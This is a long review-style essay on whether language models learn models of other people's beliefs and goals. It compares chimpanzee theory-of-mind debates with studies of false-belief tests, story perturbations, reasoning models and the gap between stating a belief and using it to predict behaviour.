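Inductive bias can favour an agent model too. Reizinger and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Which of two predictors is simpler depends on how varied the text is. If nearly every clerk in the text faces a working camera, "clerks leave the till alone" is simpler than a formula that includes beliefs and guilt. If the text covers thousands of combinations of beliefs, goals and downsides of acting, one formula is much shorter than a list of what happens in each.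 Underdetermination therefore shows only that low loss can't rule out surface regularities, not that models learn them.

### The same dispute about chimpanzees

Animal researchers have debated this problem for decades. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue that a chimpanzee could do everything people take as evidence of a theory of mind by forming abstract categories of behaviour. For example, it could recognize a threat display from pursed lips and bristling hair, and expect a charge, without attributing anger to the other animal.

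Povinelli and Vonk apply this argument to an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, who placed a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room and hid food between them. The subordinate went for the food more often if the dominant hadn't watched the experimenter hide it. The subordinate may have understood that the dominant didn't know where the food was. Povinelli and Vonk reply that the subordinate needed only a rule about behaviour: a dominant that was present and facing the food will go after it, and one that was absent won't. The rule still works if the experimenters replace the dominant that watched with one that didn't.

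Povinelli and Vonk argue that more controls of this kind won't help, because a chimpanzee can tell what another has seen only from its behaviour, such as which way it faced. Any chimpanzee that attributes seeing must therefore already recognise this kind of behaviour, and recognising it is enough to predict what the other will do. The false-belief task has the same weakness when it is used to test a language model. "People look for things where they last saw them" is a pattern in events, and it gives the right answer for Maxi and Sally without any representation of what they believe.

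Povinelli and Vonk propose a test that avoids this problem. A chimpanzee first puts two buckets over her head, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then begs for food from two people, each wearing one of the buckets. She has never watched anyone behave with these buckets on, and the colours are arbitrary, so she can't use a category of behaviour to decide whom to ask. If she prefers the person wearing the blue bucket, she is probably using her own experience to work out what that person can see.

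Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a test based on this principle with 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes learned at close range that a white screen was opaque, and others learned that a screen that looked the same from a distance was see-through. All of them then watched the same video, in which an actor saw an object go into a box and then went behind the screen. While he was there, another character moved the object to a second box and then took it away. When the actor came back and reached between the boxes, apes that knew the screen as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object, while apes that knew it as see-through had no clear preference.

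The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.033, and there was no difference in which box the apes looked at first. A sceptic can also extend the behavioural rule. The apes may have learned that the screen blocks a line of sight, and may expect agents to search where they last had a clear line to the object. Kano and colleagues accept that their results don't exclude this. After twenty years, Povinelli wrote that the early hope that experiments could reveal such higher-order thinking in animals "requires considerable dampening".

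### What kind of test could separate the accounts

As the behavioural rule is extended to cover more ways of finding something out and more actions that might follow, it comes to resemble the account it was meant to replace. A rule that covered all of them would need something very like a representation of what the agent knows. If ten signs of a broken camera bear on ten of the clerk's decisions, linking each sign directly to each decision takes 100 links. Representing the clerk's belief reduces this to 20, ten from the signs to the belief and ten from the belief to the decisions, a saving like the one from estimating a chess player's skill.

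This suggests a test for language models. A researcher could tell the model about a shop where the camera stops recording whenever a green lamp is on, and where the clerk knows this. The researcher could then ask whether the clerk will take money, nap behind the counter or put on a show of hard work for the employer. The lamp should make theft and napping more likely and the show of hard work less likely. An association between unrecorded moments and bad behaviour would help predict the first two changes but not the third. If the clerk wrongly believes the lamp means the camera *is* recording, all three predictions should reverse. A predictor that relied on direct rules would have to learn the lamp's effect on each decision separately.

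Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend tests with a similar logic. They distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation behind them, and compare the first to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, a standard test of whether animals recognize their own reflection, without recognizing anything. They think better benchmarks change the situation but keep the underlying principle. In AGENT, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the short way is through a hole in a barrier.

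Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn, as Bloom and German did, that a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Harder tests contain more text, more characters and more physical detail, any of which can cause an error, and people do worse on some of these tests too. Experimenters should therefore include control questions about these other demands and measure human performance rather than assume it is perfect. A model's success can also be misleading if its developer trained it on earlier versions of the test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare such a model to a multiplication table that gains an entry after each mistake, which reduces the number of errors without adding any general method for multiplying.

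Testing prediction alone may be a mistake. Andrews (2005) points out that Povinelli and Vonk think people, too, make most of their predictions from behavioural categories, and proposes looking instead for signs that chimpanzees seek explanations. For a language model, explaining an action means inverse inference, which an experimenter can check against the model's forward predictions. If a model gives the earlier forecasts that an unwatched clerk will take the money (83% with mild guilt, 27% with strong guilt) and starts from even odds between the two levels of guilt, it should put the probability of strong guilt at 81% when such a clerk leaves the money alone. A model that uses separate patterns for predicting and explaining might get both forecasts right and still answer 51%, the figure for a watched clerk.

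Researchers who work on language models have a further advantage, because they can change the activity that seems to encode the clerk's belief. If a single change alters the predictions about theft, napping and hard work in the right directions, the model doesn't treat the three as unrelated patterns.

### A view in between

Both sides can be partly right. Training may produce general-purpose parts, such as ones for tracking who has seen what, recalling how objects work and comparing outcomes. A prompt about a person would then combine some of these into a partial model of that person. This model would correctly update its prediction of the person's behavior when it has the parts the case requires, and would otherwise predict the usual behavior. Andreas's "approximate, partial representations" are close to this view. It also fits the finding that some of the machinery for tracking beliefs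 is used for photographs and code (see "How models track a character's beliefs internally").

There is a precedent in psychology. As Kano and colleagues explain, Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have, from infancy, a minimal system that records which objects an agent has encountered and where. This is enough to predict where Maxi will look, but it can't represent a mistake about *what* something is. Imagine that a shop's owner, whom the clerk has never met, comes in as a customer. The minimal system would record that the clerk has seen the owner, and so would predict that the clerk will be on best behaviour. But the clerk thinks the owner is just a customer, and may well complain to them about the owner. Ravens seem to have a different partial ability. According to *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, the birds generalized from their own use of a peephole to what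 a hidden rival might see, but as a group they didn't allow for the limited angle of view from each peephole.

Some errors by language models fit the view that they learn only surface regularities. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues on a story about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models often answered that a person who looked at the bag would believe the label. Many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implies, so they seem to have come from poor knowledge about transparent bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A sceptic could reply that the extra words just made the right answer a more familiar continuation. An experimenter could test this by stating the same fact in unusual wording, or by adding equally suggestive words about something irrelevant.

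The intermediate view's weakness is that almost any mixture of successes and failures seems to fit it. Its supporters can make it testable by saying in advance which part a model lacks, and therefore which errors it will make and what information would correct them. The table shows what to expect under each view.

| Evidence | Models learn a general agent model | Models learn surface regularities | Models assemble partial, local agent models |
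|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed tests | Answers change when a belief, goal or cost changes, and stay the same when only the wording does | Answers follow familiar wording, and accuracy falls as cases become less like the training text | Errors cluster where a particular part is missing, and supplying what it would have contributed corrects them |
| Forward and inverse judgements | They agree in every domain, as Bayes' rule requires | They agree only where the training text covers both | They agree in some domains and conflict in others |
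| Internal mechanisms | Changing one representation of a belief alters many different predictions correctly | Probes may detect beliefs, but changing that activity has no consistent effect on predictions | Reusable parts track beliefs and also serve other tasks, but don't always affect the predicted action |
| People in new situations | Predictions change in the right direction and by about the right amount, even in rare situations | Predictions repeat usual conduct or the typical story | Predictions are right in some domains and revert to usual conduct in others |
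| A result that would count against the view | Failures continue after the prompt supplies every relevant fact, on questions that people answer correctly | One sentence about an invented device correctly changes many predictions, including some that go against the usual association | One mechanism works equally well in every domain, or errors have no connection with the parts that a model lacks |

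## False-belief tests and small changes to them

Researchers can check whether a language model tracks beliefs by giving it the tests that psychologists give to children. They have done this many times since 2023, often changing the stories so that the right answer changes too. Hu and colleagues observe that the evidence is mixed and that more tests haven't brought agreement. Results have changed as models improved, but researchers also disagree about what the results mean. Some think a model that fails a slightly altered story never tracked beliefs, while others think a model that passes enough stories does track them.

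### Forty tasks with controls

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested 11 language models on 40 new false-belief tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, to keep the models from relying on memorized answers.

Each task had eight scenarios. In one, a character has a false belief, for example because a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Three controls keep most of the wording but make the belief true, for instance by leaving the bag open or having somebody tell the character what is in it. The other four scenarios reverse the answers, so a bag of chocolate is labeled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly, two for each scenario. A model that always repeats the label fails the controls, and one that answers "chocolate" because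 it is the more likely word fails the reversed versions. Random guessing between two answers would solve one task in 65,536.

Smaller and older models solved none of Kosinski's false-belief tasks. GPT-3 (November 2022 version) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%. ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children did in earlier studies. Kosinski thinks something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, but he allows for other explanations (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*).

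Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to *PNAS*, the journal that published Kosinski's study in 2024. They argue that such a sudden jump probably means that developers had trained or engineered the newer models to solve these tasks. But the scoring exaggerates the jump, because a task counts as solved only if the model answers all 16 prompts correctly. If a model's errors were independent, it would solve 20% of tasks by answering about 90% of prompts correctly (0.904¹⁶ ≈ 0.20), and 75% of tasks by answering about 98% correctly (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75). Errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would reduce this effect, but the scoring can still make steady progress look sudden.

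### Small changes and large drops

Kosinski posted an early version of the study in February 2023, and the psychologist Tomer Ullman responded the same month with altered tasks. In the standard form of one task, a bag contains popcorn, but the label says "chocolate". A character who has never seen the bag and can't see into it reads the label, so the character should think the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent but kept the label. The character can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed the standard version of such tasks but failed many of the altered ones.

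Other alterations worked in a similar way. In one, the character couldn't read the label, and in another, the character had filled the bag personally. In stories like Sally and Anne's, either the object was on a container instead of in it, someone told the absent character about the move, or the question was about the person who had moved the object. Ullman concluded that what the models have is "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

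Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of stress tests and named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. According to a summary by Babarczy and colleagues, minor changes to the tests often lowered the models' accuracy, as one would expect if the models relied on shallow shortcuts.

The lowest scores come from ExploreToM, a 2024 project in which a program searches many possible stories for ones that are difficult for models. Accuracy on these stories was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures don't show how often the models fail in general, because the search selects for failure. For example, if a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, it scores 0% on a test made up of only the 500 it got wrong. If it fails those questions when asked again, its errors have a stable cause.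 But a model could score 0% on such a test and still track beliefs correctly in most stories.

### People fail some of the variants too

Ullman's argument relies on the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would cope with the changes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared three models with 1,907 people. In their standard story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. All three models and nearly all the people correctly said that Lucy would look in the cupboard.

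In the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 757 people read either a standard story or one of four variants, with about 150 people for each version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed three of the variants: one with transparent containers, one in which Lucy left the juice on top of the cupboard and Mia moved it to the top of the fridge, and one in which Mia told Lucy about the move. People also did badly on the first two, often saying that Lucy would look where she had left the juice, although she could see it as soon as she came in. They did better when Mia told Lucy about the move.

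Strachan and colleagues can't tell whether people and models followed a familiar script or overlooked the physical facts. They point out that in both variants that people failed, Lucy's belief can change only after she comes back. The question may also be ambiguous, since "where will she look?" could mean the first place she checks, before she has noticed anything.

A hypothetical example shows how much the human results matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to track beliefs or to use a shortcut, and that models using the shortcut fail the transparent variant 95% of the time. If systems that track beliefs fail it only 5% of the time, one failure raises the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 95%. If they fail it 60% of the time, the probability rises to only 61%. The variant in which Mia tells Lucy was therefore better evidence against GPT-4 than the more famous transparent one.

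A test can also misjudge a model because of how the model tends to answer. Strachan and colleagues used a test about social blunders, in which Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't say, which counted as wrong. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Its earlier errors came from being too cautious to commit to an answer, possibly because of its post-training. LLaMA2-70B beat people on the original test, but follow-up stories suggested that it did so only because it tended to say that speakers didn't know things.

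### Which changes cause the errors

Making a bag transparent and making a character unable to read change what a reader has to work out in different ways, and grouping both as "perturbations" hides that difference. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) separated ten kinds of change. They wrote seven basic stories, altered each in up to ten ways and produced 1,088 questions. They tested six openly available post-trained models from 2023 and 2024, none of them a reasoning model. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down what the character believed at the end of every sentence.

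The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on questions about the character's belief. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Change to the story | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| The question is about a different character | 72% | 77% |
| The object changes by itself, as when a mango ripens | 56% | 44% |
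| The character relies on what the container usually holds | 51% | 52% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
| The character infers the contents from what the giver knows about her tastes | 38% | 26% |
| A known trickster describes the contents | 36% | 61% |
| The character can't read the label | 35% | 27% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 33% | 24% |

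Irrelevant details made no difference to the models' direct answers. Accuracy fell mainly when a change affected what the character could see, know or work out. Several scores are well below 50%, which suggests that the models often applied the wrong rule rather than guessing. This is roughly what the surface-regularity view predicts, because the answers stayed close to the familiar story when the character's belief had changed.

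Some of the changes test more than beliefs. For example, a model that doesn't know how mangoes ripen can't work out what a character will expect to find. Many errors about transparent bags disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out what transparency implies. Nickel and colleagues didn't test people on their stories, so nobody knows how many of the models' errors people would also make.

Two of the changes come closest to testing an agent model, because the right answer depends on somebody's goal. In one story, Esther shakes a gift box and hears small pieces that could be chocolate truffles or licorice. The card says that her parents are sure she will like the present, and she has told them that she likes truffles but not licorice. The box contains licorice. To see that Esther expects truffles, a model has to combine what her parents know with their wish to please her. The models usually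 failed, and did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. In the other change, which involves a known trickster whose goal is to mislead, written reasoning raised accuracy from 36% to 61%. If the models had one general procedure for reasoning about motives, written reasoning would probably have helped with both. The difference fits the view that models have partial abilities that work only in some cases.

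Nickel and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can reduce the influence of details from early in the story, such as a character being unable to read. They also found that models answered correctly more often when their written steps were correct, so many wrong answers probably came from a wrong step. The correlation was moderate in most models and doesn't prove that the steps determined the answers.

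These comparisons use few questions. Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the six models, improved from 43% to 57% on transparent containers when it wrote out its reasoning, but each figure comes from 14 questions. The 95% confidence intervals are 22–67% and 33–79%, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Averaging the six models reduces the noise only somewhat, because they all answered questions about the same few stories.

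### What reasoning models still get wrong

Most of the failures Ullman found have disappeared in reasoning models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, running Claude both with and without reasoning. A model earned full credit if its answer and explanation were both right, and half credit if they came close or if it corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the average score on two questions about each story, where 1 is perfect.

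| Altered story | Claude, reasoning off | Claude, reasoning on | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jake finds a see-through box of toys with a label for shoes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Jake needs directions but can't read the road sign | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A friend has told Jake to ignore the label | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
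| Lin phones Adu to say that he will move a flower | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium while Adu is away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lin moves the flower from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase while Adu is away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four reasoning models passed the story in which Lin phones Adu, a type of story on which people and GPT-4 had performed differently in the study by Strachan and colleagues. The two stories that the models still fail closely resemble the two variants that people failed. These failures are therefore poor evidence that the models lack a theory of mind, although models and people may fail for different reasons. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well pass these two stories too.

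Oddly, the models can handle a see-through shoe box but not a transparent bag. de Haan and colleagues suggest that the flower stories require a reader to picture the scene, which a model would have to replace with many steps of verbal reasoning. A simpler explanation is the wording. The shoe box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while the flower story mentions a transparent bag and an aquarium and leaves the reader to work out what Adu would see. This would fit Pi and colleagues' finding that stating such implications helps. But the stories also differ in when the belief changes, because Adu, like Lucy, can learn the truth only after coming back. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding only "so anyone who enters can see the flower" to Adu's story.

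Turning on Claude's reasoning improved its scores on four of the seven stories. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake, who had just put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes", would believe his own label. When asked why, it corrected its answer, explaining that Jake knew the label was wrong because he had written it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them better at finding solutions they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. The example supports this, although the follow-up question may also have prompted the correction.

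If they are right, much of the ability was there before the models learned to reason at length. But it may not have come from next-token prediction alone, because Claude with its reasoning turned off is still a post-trained model. Babarczy and colleagues describe earlier work by van Duijn and colleagues that included four base models. Those models scored below seven- to eight-year-old children, and their scores fell slightly when the experimenters changed the stories. Seven models with instruction training matched or beat the children and were mostly unaffected by the changes. Instruction training may have taught the models about minds, or only how to answer questions, which base models do unreliably.

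### Seeing false beliefs where there are none

A model that has learned to expect false beliefs will pass false-belief tasks but fail when the character knows the truth. Pang and colleagues predicted this pattern for models that developers had trained on such tasks. They argued that a model should not infer a false belief when the container is transparent, and that a model that does has probably had explicit training.

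Benchmark results from Kim and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, match the first half of this prediction. On rewritten versions of the Sally and Anne story, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief questions. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, got 38.5% and 80.5%. Across both question types, o1-preview averaged only 68% and GPT-4o 59.5%, so o1-preview's perfect score on false-belief questions would be misleading on its own.

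Users can choose how much reasoning o3-mini does. At low effort, it answered 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions correctly. At high effort, those scores were 99.5% and 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. More reasoning made o3-mini more likely to infer false beliefs, but no better at telling when a character had one. But with more reasoning, the larger o1 model's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%.

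It is less clear whether this pattern is a sign of explicit training. People also inferred false beliefs in the transparent and "on top" stories, though nobody had trained them on Ullman's tasks. Stories in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away are usually about the owner's mistake, because otherwise there would be little reason to tell them. People or models that have learned this will expect a false belief and may miss the detail that rules it out. A model could learn this expectation from ordinary text, without explicit training.

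One model's written reasoning shows this expectation. Claude's reasoning summary for the story about the flower on the chest correctly states where Adu put the flower and where Lin moved it. It then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It doesn't mention what Adu can see on entering the room. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, but here the error follows from treating the story as a standard false-belief test.

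### Stories that models may have read

The tests appear in training text, along with their answers and much discussion. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics have cited this against the high scores that Strachan and colleagues found for GPT-4. Strachan and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and for every published test they wrote new stories with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new stories about social blunders. LLaMA2-70B did better on the new stories about hints, but so did people, presumably because those stories were easier.

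A model can't pass a new story just by repeating an answer it has read, but it could still use a learned template, fitting Lucy, Mia and the orange juice into the pattern of Sally's story. Pang and colleagues therefore want tests with "radically different patterns" from those in the published literature, not just new names and objects. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Zhuang Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a large set of theory-of-mind questions from scratch. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. But the questions also covered other abilities, so the gap doesn't measure how much familiarity had helped GPT-4 on other tests.

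Tests that involve beliefs about beliefs are harder to fit to a simple template. In a second-order version of Sally and Anne's story, the model has to say what one character thinks the other believes. All the models that de Haan and colleagues tested passed this version, except for one error by Grok-3-mini, which confused what the two characters knew. Street, Siy and colleagues examined longer chains of this kind in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. De Haan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, performed at or near the adult level in that study. A model could still pass the simpler versions by keeping a record of who was present at each event, but that record would already contain much of the information needed to represent the characters' beliefs.

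Babarczy and colleagues used a different test, the Strange Stories, which was published in 1994 and covers lies, jokes and other remarks that don't mean what they seem to. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully says the tanks are in the mountains. The correct explanation is that he is double bluffing, telling the truth because he expects them not to believe it. To explain his answer, a language model has to combine the soldier's goal with his belief about what his captors believe, so the story tests more of an agent model than asking where Lucy will look.

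The researchers either removed hints, such as the statement that the prisoner will certainly lie, or added distractions, such as a concussion from the fighting. They compared five models with 30 university students, each of whom read one version of every story. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students', and neither change lowered them significantly. Distractions did lower the students' scores. When hints were removed, the scores of three small models, Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3, fell more than the students' did. GPT-3.5 scored lower overall, but the changes didn't affect its scores significantly more than they affected the students'.

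These results show that irrelevant details can mislead people too, and that a strong 2024 model didn't depend on repeated hints. They are weaker evidence against memorization, because the tanks story has been in print for three decades and GPT-4o could probably recognize it with half the sentences missing. The researchers also invented stories about imaginary animals, which no model could have read before. In one, hoofed "floots" climb to heights where the air has too little oxygen, and the question is how scavengers that climb badly eat them without hunting. On these stories GPT-4o averaged 1.43 points out of 2 and the students 1.52. The model was nearly as good as the students at working out causes in unfamiliar situations, though these stories don't involve human beliefs. Only about ten students read each version, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

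### What the tests hold constant

Even a model that passed every false-belief task and every variant might have only part of an agent model. In nearly all these stories, the character wants to find something or is asked what a container holds. The tests vary what the character believes, but not the character's goals or the drawbacks of acting on them. In the example of the clerk at the till, this would be like changing the clerk's estimate of the chance of detection but never the fine or the guilt.

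A rule that people look for things where they last saw them, updated with anything they have since seen or heard, could therefore pass most of the tests. But it couldn't predict whether Lucy would bother to fetch the juice if the fridge were a mile away, or what she would tell Mia if she wanted to keep the juice for herself. The exceptions are the gift, the trickster and the double bluff, and only on the double bluff has a model been compared with people and done about as well.

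Muchovej and colleagues make the related objection that the usual benchmarks don't test for a causal model that connects mental states to behaviour (see "Whether attributed beliefs and goals guide predictions and choices"). Answers alone also can't show whether a language model that passes a test uses a stored pattern or a representation of the character's belief. Researchers have also studied this question by examining models' internal activity (see "How models track a character's beliefs internally").

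## Whether attributed beliefs and goals guide predictions and choices

An agent model has to connect beliefs and goals to actions, so a language model could track everyone's beliefs and still not have one. A language model with an agent model should also be able to explain an action by beliefs and goals, in a way that fits its predictions about similar people. Some researchers have tested for this connection by checking whether a language model's answers are consistent with one another. Others have given models choices that turn out well only if the models consider what somebody else knows or wants.

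### One problem in two settings

Muchovej and colleagues invented a scenario small enough that they could test GPT-4o on every possible case. Jason stands in a corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes only apples, only oranges or both. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three tastes make 243 cases. For each case, the researchers described the whole situation to GPT-4o and asked which container Jason would open.

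They compared the answers with a rational-action model, in which Jason weighs the fruit he expects to find against the walk. He should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so the right answer is "box" 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched this model better than they matched simplified versions that left out beliefs, tastes or distance. They also matched it better than they matched a rule that always picks the box, so GPT-4o wasn't just giving the more common answer.

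The researchers then moved the same problem to a foreign film festival, where a visitor who doesn't speak the language can choose a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and the wait replaces the walk. The full rational-action model again fitted GPT-4o's answers best, but less closely than before, and a version that ignored the visitor's beliefs came second. The researchers also described what the character did and asked GPT-4o to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both. If GPT-4o used one agent model throughout, its answers in one setting should closely predict its answers in the other.

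| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for. That share is about 61% for beliefs, 23% for actions and 3% for desires.

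Differences between the settings may explain some of this. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who hates romance can't watch just the action half of an action-romance. An 85-minute wait also deters people more than a 50-step walk. And some of the questions about desires have no sensible answer. In five of the nine combinations of beliefs, nobody who followed the rational-action model would cross the room, whatever fruit they liked, yet GPT-4o had to infer Jason's tastes from his crossing it. Even so, a correlation of 0.18 is very low for a system that is supposed to have a general grasp of how desires lead to actions.

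### Explaining an action and predicting it

An agent model can be consistent even if it is wrong about people, so Muchovej and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's explanations with its own predictions, regardless of whether either was correct. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. Suppose GPT-4o predicts this walk with probability 0.9 for someone who likes only apples, and 0.05 for someone with each of the other two tastes. If it initially treats the three tastes as equally likely, then by Bayes' rule it should assign probability 0.9 to Jason liking only apples.

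A more lenient check, which didn't require Bayes' rule, tested whether GPT-4o had predicted the same action for a person with the beliefs or desires it inferred. For example, if GPT-4o explained Jason's walk by saying that he likes both fruits, but predicted that someone who likes both would open the box, the explanation failed. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated. This conclusion is too strong, since a noisy system with a single agent model would also be less than perfectly consistent. They chose not to use people as a standard, so it isn't clear how consistent a person would be across hundreds of such questions. But the result counts against one version of the intermediate view. If GPT-4o had a separate, narrow agent model for each setting, its predictions and explanations should have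 agreed within each setting. The correlations suggest instead that it has a fairly general ability to infer beliefs and a much weaker grasp of desires.

They tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November of that year. They took its answers from its next-word probabilities, so it could not reason in writing first. They expected other language models to perform similarly, but models have since done better on related tests, which makes this doubtful for current ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three studies on a newer model.

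### Stating a belief without using it

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories, and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. In one story, the chips in a can of Pringles have gone mouldy, and Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and goes to pay. Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? A later version of the study covers 21 models, including GPT-5. The table shows the accuracy of six of them. Guessing would give 50%.

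| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All six models nearly always said that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it. A predictor makes the same error when it uses the true chance of detection instead of the clerk's own estimate. Guessing can't explain scores as low as 10% on the last question, so the models must have consistently judged Mary as if she had known.

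One reason may be that writers mention a mouldy can because somebody is going to find the mould, so a model trained on stories has learned to expect the discovery. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, without addressing whether the neighbour knew. The question about what was reasonable is also somewhat ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome even if Mary wasn't at fault. But people answered the three types of question more consistently than the models did.

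When Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answer about what Mary knows, accuracy in predicting what she will do rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less. So these models could usually predict an action from a belief when the prompt stated it, but often failed to use the belief otherwise. The reminder was less effective for judgements, raising Claude's accuracy to 84.1% but Llama's to only 25.8%.

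Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three smaller models to see whether such failures occur because models lack the ability or because they don't use it. In 99.4% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people in the SimpleToM stories knew, but it predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, and a few steps of extra training on a solved question from a similar story raised it further, to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved question in the prompt, without training, raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both scores should have risen if the example had taught the model to consult the person's beliefs.

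According to Saxena and colleagues, a model's recovery after seeing a solved example shows that ordinary questions understate what it can do, but the example may also teach it something new. The gap also depends on the test. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the three models scored at most 8.5 percentage points higher on questions about mental states than on questions that required applying them.

*DialToM* (2026) gave 14 models a description of the speakers' mental states, without the dialogue, and asked them to forecast how the conversation would go. The models had inferred mental states from full dialogues with at least 80% accuracy, but most did no better than chance at forecasting from those states alone. When the dialogue was available, they could pick the right continuation from its wording and topic. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, and adding its reasoning to weaker models' prompts helped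 them too. This suggests that most models were relying on surface regularities, and that at least one had a usable method for predicting behaviour from mental states.

Training can also directly target the step from belief to action. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding models for solving problems with short if–then rules that connect what a person perceives, believes and does. This improved average accuracy by 7.2% over similar training with free-form reasoning. But an ability gained this way would come from post-training, so it would provide little evidence about what next-token prediction teaches.

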